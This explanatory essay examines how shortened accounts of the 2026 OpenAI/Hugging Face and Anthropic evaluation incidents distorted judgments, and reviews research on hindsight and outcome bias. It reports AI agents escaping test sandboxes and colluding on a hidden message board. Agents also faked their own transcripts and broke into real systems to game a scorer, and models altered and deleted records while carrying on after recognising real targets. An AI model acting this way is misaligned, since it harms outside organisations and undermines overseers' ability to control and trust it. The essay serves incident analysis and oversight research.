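# How shortened accounts of AI incidents distort the judgments of decision-makers

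## What is AI incident evidence, and who shortens it for whom?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events that lead to harm, such as injury, violated rights or damaged property, and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses, in line with safety research. The wider definition suits a study of evidence better because a near miss leaves the same kinds of traces as an accident.

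Those traces, such as logs, interviews and design documents, make up the record of the incident. Few of the executives, regulators and legislators who decide what to do about an incident read the record. They read accounts of it, which range from long investigation reports to headlines, and many of these accounts are shortened versions of other accounts. Compression is the shortening of a record or an account for a reader who will not see the original. Psychologists, accident investigators and computer scientists have studied how it affects readers' conclusions, mostly without AI in mind. The question became practical for AI in 2026, when AI agents (models that take a series of actions with software tools to complete a task) broke into the systems of outside companies and lawmakers had to respond.

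### From the record to the decision

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of material that investigators need when an incident involves an agent. Activity logs hold the prompts, the web pages and other inputs, the model's written reasoning and its actions. System documentation covers how the developer trained and configured the model. The third kind describes the tools the agent could use and what they let it do. Public incident databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and contain almost none of this material.

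The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, left a large record. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, in environments it meant to keep sealed. Agents got out, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run.

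Even this record was imperfect. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that agents had faked some entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

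Their published report keeps the sequence of events, the agents' stated reasons and a long discussion of its own limits. It omits much of the raw reasoning. The investigators gave OpenAI more than 100 verbatim excerpts privately, and OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty. The report's limited scope matters more than the missing excerpts. Under the terms agreed with OpenAI, the investigators examined what the agents did but not the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. A reader who relies on this report alone will learn little about how OpenAI managed the agents.

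The report's opening summary keeps the warning about unreliable AI analysis. A day later, Greenblatt (2026) published a five-minute version in a post also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt kept the main findings, the limits of scope and the fact that METR took no payment, but left out the warning and OpenAI's power to redact. Readers of the post therefore see many of the same findings but fewer reasons to doubt them.

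Journalists then shortened these documents further. *Fortune* (2026) introduced the investigators' report as one of two "technical reports OpenAI published", and then explained that outsiders had written it. The error does little harm to anyone who reads the next sentence, but a headline has no room for such a clarification. The *Guardian*'s July headline was "AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, links to that story and 11 other reports in its entry *Incident 1604*. The entry's editors kept dates, company names and hedges such as "allegedly" in a two-sentence description with six dated notes. Software wrote the two-sentence summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a similar catalogue.

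A briefing, by contrast, is written to support a decision. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, gives two paragraphs to the events and most of the remaining space to recommendations and questions for Congress.

Shortened accounts can omit how many of the exercises were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the permitted way. The investigators found that agents with impossible exercises were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat.

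| Account | Who attacked | Purpose of the attack | Impossible exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, full report | About 700 agents | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked | An estimated 30 to 40% |
| Greenblatt, short version | 700 agents | Most often the same | One agent's exercise |
| AI Incident Database | "Models" | Not given, though the models "accessed test solutions" | Absent |
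| OECD | One "autonomous AI agent" | Not given | Absent |
| Covino and colleagues | "Models" | To find the answers | Absent |

Shortening did not cause all of these differences, because a short account can also repeat early errors. The OECD entry dates from July 25, a month before the investigators published their count, and the two companies had written of "an AI agent" in their first statements.

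Regulators may get even less than the readers of a memo. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. On the reporting form, developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement", according to the text of the rule on the legal site CounselStack. The state's Office of Emergency Services may pass individual reports on to the Legislature, but it is required to send only a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law therefore guarantees legislators only a summary of reports that are already short. Covino and colleagues thought that the Hugging Face incident probably fell below the reporting threshold.

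Some legislators noticed the problem and asked for the record itself. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not released the logs and had pointed instead to a conference presentation, a blog post and the outside investigation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry based on OpenAI's own report and objected, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Others acted without waiting for the investigators' report, which was still about a month away. Within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, six members of the House proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, according to a news story on the site of the Office of Rep. Lieu.

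### When a loss becomes a distortion

Every summary loses detail, and most of the loss is harmless. A summary distorts when a careful reader would draw a different conclusion from it than from the full record. The OECD entry omits the name of the software the agents used to exchange messages, but few readers would decide anything differently if they knew it. Its reference to a single "agent" is more likely to affect their judgment. A reader who believes that one agent escaped will probably look for a fault in that agent, while a reader who knows that about 700 took part, after finding a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended, will also ask why the test environments let them. This is a reasoned guess, since nobody has given readers the two versions and compared their answers.

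Distortion also differs from unfaithfulness. A summary is faithful to the extent that it says only what its source supports. A summary of the *Guardian*'s headline that mentioned one agent would be completely faithful to the headline but still mislead readers about the record. Overgeneralisation is a common form of unfaithfulness in which the summary makes a broader claim than its source, as when "some agents in this test cheated" becomes "AI agents cheat".

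The most important judgments for a person who has to act on an incident are who is to blame, what caused it, which fix to choose and how often such incidents happen.

Blame depends on what people knew at the time, which is among the first details to be cut from an account. On July 4, a week before the attack, heavy traffic from agents brought down an internal OpenAI system. Staff investigated, paused a number of tests, dealt with the vulnerability they had found and approved a restart on July 7. A one-line summary would be "outage, restart, attack". A reader who now finds the attack easy to foresee may be showing hindsight bias, which means overestimating how predictable an event was because one knows it happened. A reader who calls the restart reckless only because an attack followed shows outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result rather than by what was known when it was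 made. The restart may well have been a bad decision, but to judge that, the reader needs the evidence staff had on July 7, which doesn't fit in a one-line summary.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into the design of the system, the circumstances in which it ran and the errors of the agent itself, and one incident can involve all three. Every investigation has a rule, explicit or tacit, for when to stop looking for further causes. One that ends at "the test environment had a security hole" has not asked why so many exercises were impossible. Short accounts also tend to give causes that make a good story. "The agents wanted the answers, so they broke out and stole them" is easy to follow, and some agents did look for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the main aim was to understand the scorer. Mistaking the neat story for an explanation that the evidence supports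 is known as the narrative fallacy.

People usually choose a fix according to the cause. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in the model's aims. A decision-maker who reads only that phrase will fix the set-up. The longer account includes four runs in which a model recognised that its target was real but this did not make it stop, which points to a fix in training as well.

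To judge how often incidents happen, a reader needs to know how many cases there were in which one could have happened. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs out of 141,006, or about one run in 23,500. Without the total number of runs, a reader cannot tell a common failure from a rare one. Even the full rate comes from tests run without the usual safeguards, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. Raw counts from incident databases are even harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that they combine how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

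### Why a short account can help at all

Information theory sets a limit on what any summary can do. The data-processing inequality, in words, is that no processing of a record can add information about what happened. Let X be what happened, Y the record and Z a summary written from the record alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, draws the practical moral: "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." A writer who interviews another witness can add information, but only by enlarging the record.

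Suppose an incident had one of two causes, equally likely beforehand, and the logs establish which, so they carry one bit about the cause. A headline that would read the same in either case carries none. A summary that names the right cause nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits. A summary that always names the wrong cause carries the full bit, because a reader who knew it was always wrong could reverse it, but a reader who trusts it will be wrong every time. The inequality therefore limits loss but does not measure distortion, which depends on what the reader does with the text.

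It also assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. At ten minutes for each of the 1,300 transcripts, one person would need more than 200 hours, and the transcripts were extremely long. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing power can extract. An encrypted log and its plain text contain the same information in the classical sense, but someone who cannot break the cipher can use only the plain text. Under this measure, processing can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what limited observers can learn, which depends even on the order of the data. Both works concern formal observers and machine learning, so applying them to a busy legislator is an analogy. The analogy still explains how a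 reader can learn more from one page than from an archive that contains more information.

An experiment with human writers gives similar but qualified evidence. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, had paid online workers shorten 16 abstracts of medical papers from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and finally 64. In one condition, each worker saw only the previous worker's summary, while in the other, every worker summarised the original. Summaries in both conditions had the same lengths, so any difference came from the chaining. The chained summaries were less accurate, especially on the paper's conclusion, which they represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did. One abstract linked coffee with a lower risk of death after accounting for smoking, and the last summary in one of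 its chains contradicted that finding. But among summaries that followed the best available version from the step before, most kinds of facts, though not the central conclusion, survived at least as well as in direct summaries.

That experiment measured what happened to texts. To test directly whether an account distorts judgment, researchers give comparable groups of readers different accounts of the same event and compare whom they blame, which cause they accept or what they would do next. Psychologists have run many such experiments, but few involve AI incidents, so applying their results to AI assumes that people read about a runaway agent much as they read about a flood or a medical error. Comparisons of documents, like the one in the table above, cover real AI incidents and show exactly which facts dropped out, but they don't show whether any reader decided differently as a result.

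## How did the official accounts of the 2026 AI agent incidents change?

Anthropic and OpenAI each described their incidents several times between July and September 2026. The later accounts differ from the earlier ones on the number of incidents, the damage and the agents' motives. These differences help distinguish errors caused by shortening from errors with other causes. Anthropic's first account was more than two thousand words long, yet the company revised its central diagnosis within six weeks. Even an accurate one-line summary of that account would have repeated the mistaken diagnosis.

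### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

In each of its incidents, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and the model ended up attacking a real organisation. Anthropic published its first account on July 30, one week after it began searching old transcripts. A month later, Anthropic's interim account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), added two faults in the models to the operational fault. Anthropic published a full assessment on September 9.

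| Claim | July 30 | September 9 | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | Three incidents in six runs, the earliest in April | Four incidents in seven runs, the earliest in January | A hurried search missed some transcripts |
| Diagnosis | Mainly an operational failure | An operational failure, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models | Anthropic had trusted the models' stated reasons |
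| The newest model's decision to stop | A ground for cautious optimism | Possibly luck | Anthropic re-ran the model from that point |
| Damage to the first organisation | The model took credentials and reached several hundred database rows | It also altered records and deleted a user account | Unclear |
| Systems that installed one model's malicious software | 15, including a security company's scanner | 15, probably all security companies' scanners | Further analysis |

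The incident was missing because Anthropic, to publish quickly, had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. The incident involved an early version of the model Opus 4.6, which had accidentally put its own target out of reach. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its total of four does not include an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported on August 4 from its own tests of the Claude model Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately.

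Anthropic did not need new transcripts to change its diagnosis. In July, it concluded that the models believed the internet was a simulation because they regularly called it one in their written reasoning. But a model does not always write down everything that influences its actions. In September, Anthropic said it regretted making strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis.

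Two experiments examined Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software. In the first, Anthropic showed each response the model had received from outside systems to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run, and asked whether the response came from a real system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its reasoning. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but during the task it mostly interpreted it as part of a simulation.

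In the second experiment, Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. If the model had been acting on a false belief, a more accurate belief should have made it less likely to go ahead. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of restarts with or without the edits. It dropped the original plan only when Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of restarts.

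The model's beliefs therefore affected its actions only when the evidence left no room for doubt. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean the willingness to carry on despite possible harm, and "biased reasoning" to mean reading the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on.

The September diagnosis is also open to question. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the answers, and an edited transcript cannot recreate the original conditions exactly. Attempts to read the model's internal state more directly gave only weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so the model may have sincerely believed a conclusion it had reached by bad reasoning. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, but it no longer claims that the models' own faults mattered less than this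 operational failure.

Compression also contributed to the error within the July account itself. Anthropic wrote in a closing list that the false information about internet access had led the models to believe that real systems were simulations. That explanation did not fit four of the six runs, described earlier on the same page, in which another model, Opus 4.7, recognised its target as real. A hurried reader is more likely to remember the list than the details above it.

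Opus 4.7 seems to have made a different mistake, about whether it had permission. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask, the model usually answered that the company was real and that it was authorised to attack. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, the model acknowledged every time that nobody had.

The explanation that decision-makers accept affects which fix they choose. In restarts of the same run, adding a record that proved the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behaviour. Adding a notice that forbade access cut the share of restarts in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. A decision-maker who had accepted the July explanation might have spent money on making simulated and real systems easier to tell apart, which would have done little to change this model's behaviour.

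### One run and one victim

The most reassuring finding in Anthropic's July account came from a single run, in which the newest of the three models, a research model, recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. Anthropic listed this among its reasons for optimism, though it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. It later restarted the run repeatedly from the moment of recognition, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the restarts.

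That figure does not prove that the model would have carried on for ever. Suppose each stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance that the model had stopped after n stretches would then be

1 − 0.945ⁿ,

which passes one half at n = 13, or 130 actions. If the model's decisions depended heavily on its earlier ones, it might never have stopped. Anthropic did not know which case was closer to the truth. Its newer models behaved better in most of the later tests, so the hope that models were improving survived, but on different evidence.

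Anthropic's September account described more damage to the first organisation than its July account had. In July, Anthropic reported that four runs had extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In September, it reported that the model in one of those runs had downloaded all the users' email addresses and retrieved users' chat histories. The model had also altered records and deleted a user account, which harms users in a different way from reading their data.

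Anthropic already had that transcript in July. The published accounts don't show whether the first reading missed the deletion or somebody left it out of the post. The company explained at length why it had changed its diagnosis, but it gave no such explanation with its September description of the damage. It referred readers to the July post for "a more complete description" of the first three incidents, but that post mentions neither altered records nor a deleted account.

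One revision made an incident look less serious. In July, Anthropic wrote that 15 real systems had installed the malicious software published by Mythos 5, and identified one of them as a security company's scanner. By September it believed that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new software in isolated environments to check it for threats. A reader of the July account could easily have assumed that all 15 were unsuspecting victims. One of the scanners had still leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a company's live database.

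All these accounts come from Anthropic. On September 9, the company announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR could question employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. The September diagnosis rests on the company's own analysis and predates any findings from METR.

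### How the OpenAI incident grew

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) first described its part in the attack on Hugging Face, calling its findings preliminary. It added updates on July 28 and 29. On August 26 it published a summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a much longer technical report. Wijk and colleagues published their independent investigation the same day.

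| Claim | July 21 to 29 | August 26 | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | None given | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack | Investigators obtained more transcripts |
| Main model | "Pre-release" on July 21, then a research prototype never meant for release on July 28 | The same prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents | Clarification, then new evidence |
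| Start of the trouble | During the evaluation | May, during training | OpenAI looked further back |
| Others affected | None named on July 21, then four accounts on four other services on July 28 | Further detail on two of these, including a customer of the cloud company Modal | New evidence |
| Motive | To obtain solutions | To obtain solutions, to satisfy an imagined check, or mainly to understand the scorer, depending on the account | New evidence and different emphasis |

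OpenAI did not give the number of agents in its first post, and it switched from "the models" to "the model" within one paragraph. Headline writers used the singular, as in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) also used the singular in its headline, but its opening sentence used the plural.

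Nobody outside OpenAI could have counted the agents in July. When Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI's offices at the end of the month, they had about 80 transcripts. By their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the investigators picked random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only a minority of the messages. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

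In early August, Wijk and colleagues offered to publish on the basis of the smaller set, provided that they could describe the gaps. OpenAI agreed because collecting the rest would take much longer, but it later assembled a fuller set anyway and invited them back. They learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. A report based on the smaller set could have described its gaps accurately and still left out one of the main organisers.

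OpenAI's account of the warning signs also changed. The July 21 post describes an incident during one evaluation. In August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been leaving messages for each other since May, and that an internal team had noticed some of this activity late that month. In the technical report, it added that a June 27 monitoring alert had led staff to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

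The summary published the same day leaves that episode out, and its timeline goes directly from June 26 to July 4. Both texts came from the same company with the same evidence, so haste or ignorance can't explain the omission. Readers of both texts learn that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board, but only readers of the technical report learn that other staff had found one and let the run continue. That detail makes the failure look more like one of communication inside the company. However, OpenAI wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and used the milder "could have" in the report.

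One sentence that OpenAI published on July 21 was misleading about who discovered the attack. Directly after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The alert concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff didn't connect it to Hugging Face until July 20, after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. A reader of the July version would probably have thought better of OpenAI's monitoring than the technical report justifies.

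### Stealing answers or understanding the scorer

On July 21, OpenAI gave the agents a simple motive for breaking into Hugging Face, which was to get test solutions. It wrote that "all evidence" suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, which was strong wording given that OpenAI called the findings preliminary in the same post.

The evidence published in August makes the agents' motive stranger. To pass an ExploitGym exercise, an agent had to retrieve a secret piece of text, known as a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness. Most of the agents on the message board had already worked out the correct flag by a shortcut. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. Many therefore looked for information about the scorer, hoping to make a forbidden solution look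 legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs and passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When assigning each agent a single main motive, it labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they considered the two motives hard to separate because an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer.

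The official accounts still differed after more evidence became available. In its August summary, OpenAI still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but it also explained that many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. In the alignment section of its technical report, it wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". OpenAI had used the outside investigation in its own analysis, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the whole reason. The difference between stealing an answer and fooling a scorer may have mattered less for OpenAI's purposes, because the company was discussing reward hacking, which means earning a high score by unintended means and includes both.

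The difference matters more to someone choosing a fix. If agents attack other companies to steal answers, keeping the answers out of reach should help. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answer but attack because a scorer might reject it. Removing impossible exercises or providing an acceptable way to give up might help more in that case.

One of Anthropic's experiments supports the second approach, though with a different model. Anthropic's research model had begun attacking outsiders after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point and offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. OpenAI also planned to train its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, so its list of fixes was broader than its July account of the motive suggests.

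The revised motive has the same weakness as Anthropic's first diagnosis, in that it depends largely on what the agents wrote about themselves. The agents' behaviour gives it some independent support. They kept going after they had their flags, and some risked failing their own exercises to find out how the scorer worked. But Wijk and colleagues could not run the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's mind, in which researchers alter the evidence and see whether the model acts differently. OpenAI had sensibly deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so investigators could not use it.

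### The case for publishing early

Despite these corrections, the events of July are a strong argument against companies waiting to publish until they understand an incident. OpenAI published its preliminary findings on July 21, and said it published early to help defenders understand what had happened. Those findings led Anthropic to begin its own review on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, had identified the first three incidents by the next, and notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. If OpenAI had published nothing until its full report, 36 days after the preliminary findings, Anthropic might have gone on running tests with an open internet connection, and those organisations might have remained unaware for at least another month.

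When people demand explanations before investigators have them, a company can easily offer a motive that it has not tested. On July 24, three days after OpenAI's first post, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. It quoted one question as "How did it rationalize its behavior?" OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Five days later, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points and described strong pressure on OpenAI to say more.

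Harsh treatment of early accounts can also lead companies to disclose less. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions.

Anthropic's July description of the set-up held up, including the admission that nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. The claims that failed were about what the models believed, whether one model's restraint would be repeated, and whether the search had found everything. Anthropic said at the top of the post that it reflected the company's "current understanding", but this warning applied equally to every claim, so readers could not tell which ones were likely to change.

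The interim account of August 31 was more useful in this respect. Anthropic named the two suspected faults in the models and listed the questions its conclusions depended on, such as whether the models had worked out that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. It also named the experiments it was using to answer them and published the first results nine days later.

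## How does knowing the outcome change judgments of blame?

When OpenAI disclosed in August that staff had let a test run continue after the June 27 alert, readers already knew that an attack on Hugging Face had followed, but the staff on call in June did not. Psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome affects judgment since the 1970s. They have run separate experiments on hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias, which makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly. Either bias can make a reasonable decision look negligent.

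### The same facts with different endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first direct experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of the 1975 paper, describes how students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about. One passage was about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of its facts favoured the British, such as the small size of the Gurkha force, and others favoured the Gurkhas, such as their skill at fighting in the mountains.

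The students estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one, with a different outcome for each group. The sentence was false for three of those groups.

English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four stories, and in all of them the students who read an outcome thought it more likely than the students who read no ending did. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its odds rose.

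The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who read no ending rated the relevance of this fact 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Students who read that the British had won gave it 5.8, presumably because it explained the victory, and students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

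Fischhoff then tested whether people notice this happening to them. He gave 80 new students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly better than the 10.8 points of students who had not received this instruction. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not read an ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated how likely the others had thought it by 8.7 points on average. This last result bears most directly on blame, because anyone judging a decision-maker has to imagine what that person could have foreseen.

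Fischhoff also described a study that used real predictions, a less artificial test than a 150-word passage about a forgotten war. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. For the events they believed had happened, they later remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had.

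### From likelihood to liability

Courts face this problem whenever somebody sues for negligence. American judges often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant who failed to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. The probability must be the one that the defendant could have known before the accident.

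In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can apply this rule after an accident. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates watch a slide show with a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. An operator who watched the river in winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million in damage. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

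One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire a bridge operator. The others heard nearly the same testimony as a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a barge had lodged under the bridge and caused a flood. Only 24% of the first group wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of those who knew about the flood held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned half of the trial jurors about hindsight, but the warning made almost no difference.

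A planning hearing and a trial also differ in ways unrelated to hindsight, since a trial encourages people to look for somebody to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged this, but pointed out that real defendants face the same change of setting. Their experiment also shows that a long account does not prevent hindsight bias. The jurors heard six witnesses, including some who spoke for the city, yet most jurors still blamed the city for a choice that three-quarters of the first group had thought right.

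Knowing the outcome can sway professional judges as well as students. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a study in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges and told half of them what harm had followed. The judges were fairly junior, with one to eight years of experience. Those who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable, and for that reason more often found the defendant negligent. Knowing the outcome made no significant difference when the judges were asked whether some harm in general had been foreseeable.

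Other studies of judges have produced mixed results. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) mention one in which judges successfully ignored what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had good grounds to search. They also cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, that put the average size of hindsight bias at 0.39 and 0.35 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who does not. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. One of the meta-analyses found no difference between experts and other people.

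Strohmaier and colleagues ran experiments with 1,729 professionals, mostly lawyers and other specialists in failing companies. In the first, participants read about a chief executive's risky plan to rescue a firm, and half of them also read that the firm had gone bankrupt. Those who knew about the bankruptcy estimated its likelihood at 52%, compared with 48% for the others, but they rated the plan 1.4 points worse on an 11-point scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also considered the executive more legally responsible. Knowing the outcome made the failure seem only slightly more predictable, so hindsight bias alone probably cannot explain why they judged the decision so much more harshly.

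### Good decisions with bad results

To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to fix the probabilities and tell the reader what they are. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a doctor decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would probably add five years to the man's life, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking on a scale from −3, for an inexcusable mistake, to 3, for a clearly correct decision. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Both versions gave the risk as 8%, so the students learned nothing new about it from his death.

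Eight of the students later answered a question about whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said they should not, but their own ratings showed the bias.

Readers of a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew more than the text says. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment using gambles, where a fair roulette wheel decided the result and the gambler knew no more than the reader. In one gamble, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the guaranteed $200 instead, they rated that choice lower if they learned that the gamble he had declined would have paid off.

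Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. The doctor's decision was rated 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. This difference is far larger than the usual hindsight effect, though it comes from a single scenario.

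Most participants in the replication, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought outcomes *should* count, so they were not breaking a rule they accepted when they judged by outcome. Only 44 people thought outcomes should not count, and they showed the bias too. Participants also held the decision-maker slightly more responsible for a success than for a failure. Responsibility here includes credit, so a rating of responsibility does not always measure blame.

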